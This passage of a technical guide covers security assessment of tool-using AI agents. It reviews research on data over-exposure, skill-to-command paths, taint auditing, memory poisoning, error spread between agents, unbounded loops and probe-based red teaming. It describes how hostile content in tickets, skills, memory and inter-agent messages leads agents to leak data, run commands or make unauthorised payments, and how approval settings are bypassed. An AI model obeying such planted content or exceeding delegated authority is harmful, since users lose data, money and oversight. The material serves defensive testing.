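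Lin and colleagues label the sources and sinks by hand. They define a source as a function that returns the user's information, and a sink as one that sends data to a third party. They apply the definition of a sink loosely, counting functions that write files and create notes, which may not send anything outside the user's own systems.

AgentRaft then searches the graph for every path from a source to a sink, dropping any path that visits the same function twice. If the ticket reader and the record lookup both count as sources, the support agent has three paths: from ticket to reply, from record to reply, and from ticket to record to reply.

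AgentRaft turns each path into a test prompt. It has a template sentence for each edge that tells the agent to use the result of one step in the next, and a language model fills in details such as a file name. AgentRaft then gives the agent the prompt and records what data reaches the sink.

### Which data counts as over-exposed

Lin and colleagues define over-exposed data as:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

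The backslash means "except", ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only what both sets contain. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, and the agent sends all of it.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D_total | Everything the source returned | Payment date, amount, card number, security code |
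| D_int | What the user asked to send | Payment date, amount |
| D_nec | What the sink needs to carry out the request | The auditor's email address |
| D_trans | Everything that reached the sink | The auditor's address, payment date, amount, card number, security code |
| D_OE | Over-exposed data | Card number, security code |

Removing D_nec and D_int from D_trans leaves the card number and the security code. Both came from the record, so they are also in D_total and count as over-exposed. Comparing with D_total excludes text the model adds itself, such as a greeting that nobody asked for but that reveals nothing from the record.

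D_nec is the hardest term to settle. AgentRaft uses three language models to judge what the sink needs, based on principles from European, Californian and Chinese privacy law, and takes the majority view. For the support agent, the models might have to decide whether a reply about a late parcel needs to repeat the delivery address, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

The formula also leaves out who receives the data. If the agent sent only the date and amount, but to the wrong person, D_OE would be empty. An assessor using the formula to test the support agent would need to check separately that each reply goes to the right customer.

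### AgentRaft's results

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from MCP.so, a public directory, and used them to build four test agents, for office work, software development, social media and data analysis. They also worked out the correct edges by hand for graphs with 233 functions, and found 720. AgentRaft found 653 of these (91%) and reported 42 false ones, so 94% of the 695 edges it reported were correct.

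The main coverage result comes from the office agent alone. With 150 prompts, AgentRaft triggered over-exposure in 75 of 76 affected chains (98.68%). Prompts that a model wrote without the graph covered under 20% even after 300 attempts.

The graph clearly helps direct the testing. But the 98.68% is a share of the 76 chains that AgentRaft itself found, so a leak along a path missing from its graph would not lower the score. An earlier version of the paper counted 94 affected chains in the same scenario, which suggests the total depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

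Lin and colleagues also tested 474 chains on five existing agents, and over-exposure occurred in 759 of 2,337 tests (32%). Each chain had about five tests, so the share of chains affected is probably higher than 32%. Over-exposure occurred with 38% of prompts but in 57% of chains in the earlier version's results for the four purpose-built agents. All five existing agents used the same model and simulated tools, so the 32% figure may not hold for other models or live systems.

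Commercial products also provide some evidence. A user asked the email assistant Shortwave to find a workspace ID in a setup email and share it with a collaborator. The message it sent also contained access tokens, which work much like passwords. The path was short, from reading an email to sending one.

Lin and colleagues do not report how long their chains were. Zha and colleagues' SCAN-MCP reported 8,422 chains in a collection of 10,121 MCP servers. Of these chains, 40.5% had two tools, 33.7% had three and 25.8% had four. Most of the reported chains are unconfirmed. SCAN-MCP also stops at four tools, and it probably misses longer chains, since a quarter of those it reported reach that limit.

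### Paths from skills to sensitive operations

A graph can also show how outside content, such as an installed skill's instructions, travels through the agent's own software. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustProbe, an analyser that checks whether a skill's text can control sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file.

TrustProbe's nodes are functions in the agent's source code. TrustProbe finds each sensitive operation and works backwards through the functions that call it. Wang and colleagues applied it to 11 open-source agents and tested the paths it found with skills containing harmless markers. They confirmed a path only if the marker reached the sensitive operation by that path and they could observe a harmful effect, such as a changed test file.

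| Stage | Paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found by analysing the code | 1,566 | 100% |
| Reached during testing | 1,150 | 73.4% |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 104 | 6.6% |

Of the 104 vulnerabilities, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 disclosed files and 22 modified files. The other six involved network requests or running code.

A skill can reach a sensitive operation without controlling it, which helps explain the large drop between the last two rows. The 1,462 unconfirmed paths may still be unsafe, because Wang and colleagues used only one model and gave each group of paths at most eight rounds of revised tests or 15 minutes. Another model or more time might have confirmed some of them.

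Skills also follow these paths in ordinary use. When Wang and colleagues ran 633 real skills, 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%) followed a path behind one of the vulnerabilities. Those skills were not necessarily malicious, but a malicious skill could use a path that normal skills already take.

When Wang and colleagues moved the same instructions from an installed skill to an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities recurred. Many agents give the model a list of installed skills and instruct it to follow any that match the task, which gives a skill's text more influence. An assessor should therefore map skills and user messages as separate inputs, even when both lead to the same tools.

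Approval settings do not reliably close these paths either. Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the vulnerabilities, had such settings. With the strictest settings that still allowed unattended runs, 31 of the 89 remained. In nine of these, the agent's software never checked the setting on the route the call took, and in the other 22, the setting did not cover the operation. OpenClaw's approval rules, for example, applied to commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files. Before removing an edge from the map, an assessor has to confirm that the control covers the operation and that the software checks it on that route.

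### Missing edges

A missing edge can be more serious than a false one because every chain that depends on it disappears from the map. AgentRaft found 90.7% of the edges in its hand-checked graphs. If each edge had the same chance of being missed, independently of the others, the map would lack about a quarter of the four-tool chains, which have three edges each (1 − 0.907³ ≈ 0.25).

Matching tools' outputs to inputs misses edges between tools that exchange no data directly. *EnvFactory* (2026), which builds tool graphs for training agents, gives the example of a tool that deletes all of a user's notes. It takes no input and returns no output, so matching would leave it unconnected, although deleting the notes could do serious damage. *EnvFactory* uses a language model to add such edges afterwards.

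SCAN-MCP records two kinds of relationship between tools. A data-flow edge means one tool's output or side effect can feed another, for example through a shared file or database. An enablement edge means one tool creates a condition the other needs, as when the first logs in to an account so that the second can read it. AgentRaft records only data passing from one tool's output to another's input, so it could miss implicit propagation, as when an angrily worded ticket leads the support agent to call an escalation tool.

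Removing tool pairs that seem meaningless can also remove dangerous ones. Lin and colleagues give reading an email and then reading a file as an example of a pair that passes type matching but makes no sense. Removing this pair is reasonable when the aim is to find accidental leaks. But an attacker could send an email that names a file for the agent to open, so a security map should include the pair.

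Graphs built to make agents more useful have the same weakness. For *In-N-Out*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) had two experienced developers label the connections among 550 software functions. The developers rejected any connection that seemed unnatural, even if it was technically possible, such as searching for a friend and using that person's email address to reset a password. Leaving out such connections helps an agent plan sensible tasks, but an assessor would want to know that the agent could make them.

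AgentRaft also drops every path that revisits a function, which keeps the search finite but hides loops of repeated actions. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit. An assessor using AgentRaft on an agent that makes payments would need a separate check for such loops.

A tool can also be missing from the map. SCAN-MCP excluded 9,654 of 90,200 tools (10.7%) from its analysis because it could not match them to the code that runs them. An owner can at least list such tools and examine them by hand.

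Logs can reveal edges missing from the graph, but they cannot prove that an edge does not exist. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) explains that, for ordinary programs, recorded runs contain only the connections those runs used.

### Edges no agent would follow

Graphs also contain connections that never occur in practice. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds graphs from agents' source code and acknowledges that they include every dependency the program's structure permits, whether or not a real run would use it. This can produce false alarms, which the paper suggests reducing by testing the paths afterwards.

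Analysers can produce many false alarms. When Wang and colleagues ran an older analyser, LLMSmith, on four of their agents, only 5 of its 333 reports matched vulnerabilities that TrustProbe had confirmed. They checked the rest partly by inspecting a sample and found no other case in which a skill controlled the operation, so they counted 98.5% of the reports as false. LLMSmith also missed 15 of the 20 confirmed vulnerabilities, mainly because it recognised only a few kinds of sensitive operation. Because all 20 came from TrustProbe, the comparison does not measure how many vulnerabilities both analysers missed.

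AgentRaft tests its paths with prompts that tell the agent each step to take. In the office scenario, about 92% of these prompts made the agent follow the intended chain. This shows that the chain works when someone asks for it, but not how often the agent would choose it after an ordinary request or whether hostile text would lead the agent to follow it. A failed prompt does not prove that an edge is false, since Lin and colleagues found that the agent sometimes misunderstood a prompt or lacked an identifier that a later step required.

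### Reliance on a model's judgement

AgentRaft and SCAN-MCP both use a language model to identify which tools could connect, so their graphs depend on the model used. Lin and colleagues tested AgentRaft with three models on the office agent. It found all 76 affected chains with DeepSeek-V3.2, 69 with Qwen3-Plus and 66 with GPT-4.1. An assessor who used GPT-4.1 would have had no sign that ten chains were missing.

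Lee and colleagues tested this judgement more directly by giving models the documentation for two functions and asking whether a given output was a strong match, a possible match or no match for a given input. GPT-4.1 was right 70.0% of the time on one set of functions and 47.7% on another, while guessing would score about 33%. The pairs were deliberately hard, because they had already filtered out the obvious mismatches. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and AgentRaft's results with DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that newer ones do better.

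The pattern of errors may be more useful to an assessor than the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one set of functions and tested it on the other. On the set built around everyday apps, it missed 46% of the strong connections between different apps and 18% of those within the same app. Data often crosses a trust boundary when it moves between apps. On the other set, the model tended to predict false connections between parameters that merely looked alike.

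Given these errors, an assessor could check by hand for missing edges between tools from different suppliers, and for false edges where two parameters have similar names but different meanings.

A model's judgement also depends on what it reads. When SCAN-MCP considers a pair of tools, it gives the model their names and a summary of what each one does, drawn from the tool's code. AgentRaft relies on the tools' descriptions, so it could miss an edge created by an undeclared side effect. Zha and colleagues found that 98.39% of the edges SCAN-MCP kept were correct, but they did not measure how many it missed.

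Having several models vote can reduce errors. In a test of AgentRaft's final judgement about over-exposed data, the best single model wrongly flagged 8 fields and missed 22, while the three-model vote wrongly flagged 4 and missed 3. Voting would help less when all three models make the same error, such as trusting a misleading description.

### Growth with the number of tools

An agent with N tools has N × (N − 1) ordered pairs to consider, or 90 for ten tools and 9,900 for a hundred. *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025), which uses tool graphs to help agents choose tools, lists this growth as a limitation and suggests using simple rules to discard tools with no apparent connection.

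Running each pair of tools to see whether one's output works as the other's input would be more reliable than reading their descriptions, but *GOAT* (2025) found this too resource-intensive to do for all pairs. It starts with a graph that has too many edges, removes clear mismatches with simple checks, and runs the resource-intensive checks only on the pairs that remain.

Two published graphs show how many links such filtering can remove. Lee and colleagues' larger set of 457 functions had 1,916,351 possible links between an output and an input. Automatic filters reduced these to 48,757, and the two developers accepted 32,854, or 1.7% of the original links. The researchers inspected 100 of the discarded links and found none that a developer would realistically use. This supports using the filters to build useful software, but an attacker may use links that a developer would not.

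*ParaAgent* (2026) worked with 50,011 tools, which make about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Even after an initial selection, it needed 3,366,913 language-model judgements to find 147,503 edges. Another 16,991 tools had no edges. Few companies will have an agent with that many tools, but an agent that can search a public registry and install tools as it works could have access to thousands.

The number of paths grows even faster than the number of pairs. If an agent has ten tools and each can feed every other, there are 109,601 paths from a given source to a given sink that use no tool twice. Limiting paths to four tools, as SCAN-MCP does, leaves 65. The limit makes the search practical, but an assessor should record it because longer paths would not appear on the map.

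Keeping a graph up to date takes much less work than building it. Adding one tool to an agent with fifty creates 100 new ordered pairs and leaves the existing 2,450 unchanged. If a tool's description or code changes, only the pairs that include that tool need rechecking. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRaft's graph may need frequent checking where tools change while the agent runs. In that case, the owner could hold back each new tool until someone has checked its connections.

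## Tracing influence through rewording, memory and other agents

A tool graph shows where data could pass, but an assessor with the log of a real run also needs to know whether untrusted content influenced a particular action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' behaviour, concludes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone". Searching the action for copied text would miss much of this influence, because a model may summarise what it reads, choose a tool based on it, or store it for use in a later session.

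### Three kinds of influence

Besides the explicit and implicit propagation described earlier, Cai and colleagues identify a third way for content to get from a source to a sink, delayed reuse. All three occur in ordinary work:

| Kind | What happens | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | Some of the content, or its meaning, appears in the sink's arguments | A customer writes that the courier left her parcel next door, and the reply apologises for the delivery to a neighbour |
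| Implicit influence | The content changes whether or how the agent calls a tool, but does not appear in the call | A customer mentions that a parcel contains medicine, and the agent sets the ticket's priority to "high" |
| Delayed reuse | The content passes through memory and affects a later session | A customer is away until the 20th. The agent saves a note, and a week later it books a new delivery for the 21st |

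Delayed reuse can overlap with the other two, because a stored note may appear in the later action or only affect the decision to take it.

### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a run

Cai and colleagues' auditor, NeuroTaint, examines a run after it finishes. It needs the log of tool calls, the model's recorded reasoning, and a list of the tools that count as sources and sinks. From these it builds a graph in which each node is a tool call. Each edge carries a taint label, the label's confidence score, and the kind of evidence that supports the link.

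When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the item, even days later. Retrieval alone does not trigger a warning. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink, then examines every source that the graph connects to that call.

It looks for explicit flow first, using four tests that run from strict to loose:

1. It adds a unique marker to whatever a source tool returns, then searches the sink's arguments for the marker.
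2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of each text.
4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares the meaning of each piece, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.

The second test uses this formula:

overlap = |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|)

LCS is the longest sequence of units, such as words, that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Measured in words, a 40-word reply that shares eight words in order with a longer ticket scores 8/40 = 0.20, which is above the threshold of 0.15. The marker test changes what the agent reads, so an owner has to set it up before the run and cannot apply it to old logs.

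If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint checks for implicit influence. It replaces the source's content with a neutral placeholder, such as a message saying the search found nothing relevant. It then asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

The answer is a prediction, because the prompt describes a hypothetical run and the agent does not repeat the task. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate. When several sources reach the same sink, NeuroTaint removes them one at a time, which could hide some influence. If two emails each gave the agent enough reason to make a call, the agent would still make it with either email removed.

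### How accurate it is

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test this. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Content from the source reaches or influences the sink in only half of the scenarios, although both tools may appear in the run in the other half too. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and took the majority result.

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. FIDES, the comparison system, had a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 54.0%. The gap was widest for reuse across sessions or agents:

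| Kind of flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Implicit influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other | 28 | 27 | 10 |

The comparison probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may be due to how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. The two systems performed almost identically on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent actions. NeuroTaint had a large advantage only on the benchmark its developers built to measure this kind of influence.

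The false alarms matter more for an assessor. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the sink's text is on the same topic as the source but does not derive from it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. Such cases may be much more common in real work, where most of what a support agent reads and writes is about deliveries. If all 200 scenarios without a flow had been like this and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been 187/387, or about 48%. Cai and colleagues also used a stricter similarity threshold (0.95 instead of 0.60) for what they call safe-control policies. If that means the scenarios without a flow, the stricter threshold would have reduced the false alarms in a way an assessor could not copy, because an assessor doesn't know beforehand which scenarios contain a flow.

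Of the 13 misses, ten involved content whose resemblance to the source had faded through rewording or storage, and three involved implicit influence.

The audit takes little time and compute. It adds an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each query about a hypothetical run uses about 457 tokens (pieces of text that a model processes).

NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7% when the agent used Claude Opus 4.6, but the drop may reflect how the benchmark treats refusals rather than worse detection. Stronger models sometimes refuse to act on hostile content. The benchmark still counts the intended flow as present in those cases, so it scores the refusal as a miss by NeuroTaint.

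### Marking everything or estimating influence

NVIDIA's rule of marking everything after an untrusted input avoids these judgements. It misses a link only if someone fails to label a source or the mark gets lost, for example when the agent saves a note without it. But marks accumulate, a problem known as label creep, and an agent with long-term memory might soon have no unmarked sessions left.

Estimating influence can identify which of several sources affected an action, so it leaves fewer actions to review. But it can miss real links, as NeuroTaint did, and a correct estimate does not show whether anyone authorised the action. For example, the support agent's record lookup depends on an order number from a stranger's ticket, as the company intended.

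Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this problem with 24 matched cases. In one, a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and her account number comes from either the user or a legitimate banking tool. The payment is the same both times. The researchers removed each part of the agent's context in turn to score how strongly it supported the action. In all 24 cases, the authorised action looked more like an attack when the tool supplied the value.

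Unauthorised actions, such as paying someone else, still scored worse on average. But a threshold set to avoid flagging any authorised action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with another. The cases were constructed, so these rates may not hold in practice.

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that separates tool calls the user's task supports from those driven by what the agent read. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on their matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But it reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70 in complete runs containing text that conflicted with the user's request. An agent can continue after a blocked call, so the share of calls blocked predicts the final result poorly.

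The two approaches can work together. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tracks taint conservatively, in ordinary code that the agent cannot influence. A separate model then checks the proposed output against all the tainted records, looking for paraphrases and coded references. An assessor could use the broad mark to decide which actions to examine and estimates of influence to decide which to examine first. It would be safer not to clear marked payments or other serious actions based on an estimate alone.

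### Influence through memory

How often delayed reuse happens depends heavily on the memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one hostile instruction to a tool result during an agent's first task, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. The instruction could affect those later tasks only through memory. They compared five memory systems on 93 sequences of tasks:

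| Memory system | Runs that stored some of the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs with a later action affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems nearly always stored the instruction, whether word for word, reworded or in part. They differed much more in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti, for example, keeps a record of each session but retrieves facts extracted from it. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the record contained the exact instruction but the retrieved facts omitted it. An assessor therefore has to check what the agent retrieves from memory as well as what it stores.

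Deleting the original entry may not remove the content, because the agent can write new entries based on it. Of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction, between 13% and 32% retrieved both the original and a later version.

When Yang and colleagues tuned the instruction to each memory system, the share of affected runs rose to between 30% and 71%. The effect on later tasks was weaker in every system when the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, and it disappeared in Letta. A test that starts with an empty memory could therefore overstate the risk for an agent that has been in use for months.

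*Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated delayed reuse beyond these five systems, in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more gives hostile content more opportunities to influence agents but also helps them with long tasks, so restricting memory makes those tasks harder.

### What a second agent adds to the map

A second agent has its own permissions, which makes the unsafe escalation mentioned earlier possible. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but omits the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but has no way to check that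 the user authorised only a summary.

An arrow between two agents should therefore show what the original task allowed as well as what data moves. More strictly, *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every agent in the chain to be able to prove cryptographically that its authority comes from a human's grant.

Permissions can also change while the chain is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start of the task would miss the change. It warns that delegated agents may keep running after their supervisor stops, and that an agent may launch another to do something the first is not allowed to do. An assessor therefore needs to record which agents can start others and what stops them.

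Shared memory can connect agents that never exchange a message. If the support agent and the refund agent share notes, text from a ticket could reach the refund agent through them. The map needs an edge from every agent that can write to the memory to every agent that can read it. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a single agent used one memory for office work, travel, banking and messaging. In four of the five memory systems they tried, an instruction aimed at one kind of work also took effect during another, though less often.

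Messages between agents need taint marks too. The failure in the invoice example depends on the finance agent treating the request as approved. If the message carried a mark showing that the sender had read untrusted text, the finance agent's software could require fresh approval before paying.

### How far errors spread between agents

In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured how errors spread through groups of agents. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six popular frameworks they tested, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some groups where one agent was assigned to review the work.

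How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that started with the central agent reached the whole group. An error that started with one of the other agents reached 9.7% of the group in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread with this equation:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

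Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t, β is the chance that one affected agent passes it to another, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. For groups in which all agents exchange messages, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. An agent that reads one affected agent's output therefore has a 37% chance of adopting the error in that round, and an agent that reads five has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵). The estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents rarely dropped the error once they had adopted it. The equation treats each exposure as independent, which may be unrealistic if all the agents use the same model.

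Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how factual errors given to agents affect final answers. They tested six arrangements of agents with three models on questions that require facts from several documents. When every agent that read the shared input received a factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

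The second result doesn't necessarily contradict Xie and colleagues' finding that one error can reach every agent, because the two studies tested different things. Xie and colleagues placed the error in the first agent's standing instructions, which a model is likely to trust, and counted how many agents adopted it. Yu and colleagues placed it in an agent's input and checked the final answer, which may be right even if some agents accepted the error.

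The map alone is a weak guide to how far an error will spread. *ValueFlow* (2026) tested a formula based on an agent's position in the group and how easily agents influence each other. The formula explained only about 12% of the variation in how far changes in the agents' expressed values spread. The map can still show which agents' output many others read, and Xie and colleagues' results suggest examining those agents first.

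### Loops without an effective limit

An agent's output can also feed back into the agent and lead it to repeat the same step, so one request can set off an unlimited series of model and tool calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, an analyser that searches source code for such loops.

IAL-Scan first translates code from eight agent frameworks into a common format that records model calls, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits. This matters because many loops are not written as explicit loops. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it, or let two agents hand a task back and forth.

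The analyser then builds a graph and looks for feedback paths, which are groups of steps that can lead back to themselves. It selects those that an agent can reach and that either repeat resource-intensive actions or keep adding to stored data, such as the conversation history.

Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A cap of ten turns on one agent, for example, is not enough if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model deciding to stop does not count as a limit.

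The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects. It found 340 candidates for loops without an effective limit, which a language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each one and confirmed 68, in 47 projects (0.7%). They did not confirm that any of these loops had run out of control in use.

Of the 68 loops, 17 were retries after an error, the most common type. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. In one assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for a real answer and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. Nearly all of the loops could run up large bills or tie up the model service.

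All six false alarms were real loops that did have a limit, but it was set somewhere the analyser could not interpret, such as in a framework's default settings. Misses are harder to count. Checking alerts from two other methods turned up seven, but this check covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. The language model's filtering also varied. Two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops, although the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time. An assessor able to review more code could skip the filter and check every candidate by hand.

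## Testing mapped chains in a contained environment

A map shows only which chains are reachable. A chain is demonstrated once someone has made the agent carry it out and recorded the result. Many reachable chains are never demonstrated, including most of the paths TrustProbe found from skills to sensitive operations.

Owners can often act on a reachable chain without testing it. If the support agent's lookup account can read every customer record, the company has good reason to narrow that permission even if no one has shown a leak. Testing is more useful when the fix is expensive or the owner doubts that the chain would work. After fixing a chain that worked in testing, the owner can also repeat the test to check that the chain now fails.

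The result of a successful test applies only to the conditions tested, including the model, the agent's settings and the content the agent read. For example, triggering a chain with AgentRaft's guided prompts does not show that hostile text could trigger it too.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. If an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, since an attack with that rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A chain that testers could not demonstrate should therefore stay on the map until the owner removes a tool, permission or data flow it depends on.

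### Placing test content partway through a workflow

When an attack fails in a test of a whole chain, the tester may not learn why. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, give the example of a research assistant that searches a large collection of documents. A tester adds a hostile document to the collection and looks for its effect in the final report. If there is none, the model may have resisted the attack by reading the document and ignoring its instructions, but it may also never have seen the document, because the search missed it or a ranking step discarded it.

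The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, published a method in November 2025 that separates these possibilities. They call it Agent Red Teaming via Probes. It treats the workflow as a graph, in which the nodes are models, tools, memory stores and people, and the edges are what they pass to each other. The tester uses two kinds of probe:

1. An injection probe adds test content to the data at one chosen point, such as between the search tool and the model that summarises the results.
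2. Evaluation probes measure the effect of that content at one or more later points.

Comparing the measurements shows which steps let the content through and which step weakens or stops it. With this method, testers also do not need to craft a document that the search will reliably find, or a new one whenever a developer changes the search.

Suppose a tester adds a harmless marker phrase to the output of the support agent's ticket reader, then looks for it in the agent's saved notes and in its reply. If the phrase appears in the notes but not in the reply, something between the two kept it from the customer. But the phrase is still in memory, so the tester would need to run a later session to see whether it resurfaces.

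Ghosh and colleagues advise injecting content where outsiders could realistically introduce it, such as user requests, web results, retrieved documents and messages between agents. An assessor who has already drawn the trust boundaries can take these injection points from the diagram. Evaluation probes go wherever the content should have a visible effect.

### What a test definition contains

Each test starts from a definition that Ghosh and colleagues call a threat snapshot. It has five parts, which a harmless test of the support agent could fill in like this:

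| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection probe | Where the test content enters | The ticket reader's output |
| Evaluation probes | Where the tester measures its effect | The saved note and the reply |
| Objective | What the content should make the agent do | Mention an invented product in a reply about a late parcel |
| Metric | How to score the result from 0 to 1 | 1 if the product's name appears, otherwise 0 |
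| Expected output | What the metric looks for | The invented name |

The definition does not include the test content. Adding the content produces a runnable test. Keeping the content separate from the definition lets testers try many versions of an attack against the same objective and compare the scores. It also lets an assessor show a reviewer what the tests covered without sharing working attacks.

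To choose scenarios, Ghosh and colleagues consider what the agent is for, what it can do, who could introduce content at each injection point, and the worst outcome that could follow. This rules out some tests, such as testing whether an agent with no payment tool can make a payment. Users would not normally attack an agent to steal their own data, so a test of data theft should start from content that somebody else could supply.

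The metric depends on the attack's objective. An exact match works for a fixed phrase, and a text similarity measure can find a longer passage that the agent has partly changed. Another metric detects refusals, for attacks meant to stop the agent from working. For less clear-cut objectives, such as biasing the advice in a report, the researchers used a language model as a judge. They gave it specific instructions for each scenario and limited its scores to 0, 0.5 or 1.

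### Results from NVIDIA's research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from a user's documents and the web. The assistant turns the user's request into search queries, summarises the sources, searches again to refine the summary, and formats the final report. The researchers measured the effect of the test content after each of the last three steps. In some scenarios the assistant researched a medical topic using 43 papers, and in others a company's finances using 92 documents.

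They wrote 22 scenarios and paired each with 21 attacks: one baseline and 20 adapted to the scenario. Human testers wrote the first attacks for each scenario, and Lakera's software generated variants. They ran each attack five times to allow for variation between runs, for a total of 2,310 runs (22 × 21 × 5). With three measurements per run, this gave 6,930 scores.

| Where the test content entered | Scenarios | Mean risk after the first summary | Mean risk in the final report |
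|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents and web results | 14 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| The user's request | 8 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

By the end of the workflow, the effect of hostile content from outside sources had fallen by about 55%. The later steps did not reduce the effect of hostile requests from the user.

The paper also attributes a "68% and 65% reduction" in risk from outside content to the two later steps. Reductions of that size would leave a score of about 0.04, not the reported 0.17. The figures fit if they are the shares of risk that remained after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17. In that case, each step removed about a third of the remaining risk.

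The two rows may differ partly because the scenarios had different objectives, and not only because the content entered at different points. Half of the user-request scenarios asked for dangerous information about making an illegal drug, while the outside-content scenarios included unrelated links, false figures and biased advice. A report-writing step may be more likely to drop an irrelevant link than to change the subject of a report the user requested. To isolate the effect of the entry point, testers would have to pursue the same objectives from both entry points.

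A low mean score can also hide attacks that work. At least one run succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some with very low mean scores. The researchers then chose a few scenarios in which the assistant had added unrelated links or text to its report, and changed the final step's instructions to forbid this. Mean risk fell by about half, but at least one attack in each of these scenarios still succeeded completely. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so an owner should look at the highest score as well as the mean. The researchers did not measure whether the new instructions also made the assistant's ordinary reports worse.

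### How far the results apply to other agents

The research assistant follows a fixed workflow, with loops that run a set number of times. Ghosh and colleagues chose it partly because results are easier to interpret when the agent does not choose its own tools. A level 3 agent would be harder to test this way because hostile content could change which steps it takes. If it led the support agent to close a ticket without replying, a probe on the reply would find nothing, and a tester who checked only that probe might conclude that the agent had resisted the hostile content.

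The assistant's tools can only search and read, so none of the tests covered an agent misusing its tools. The study shows how hostile content can affect a report, but not whether it could cause a chain of actions that ends in a payment or a deleted file. It also left out attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and failures that happen without an attacker.

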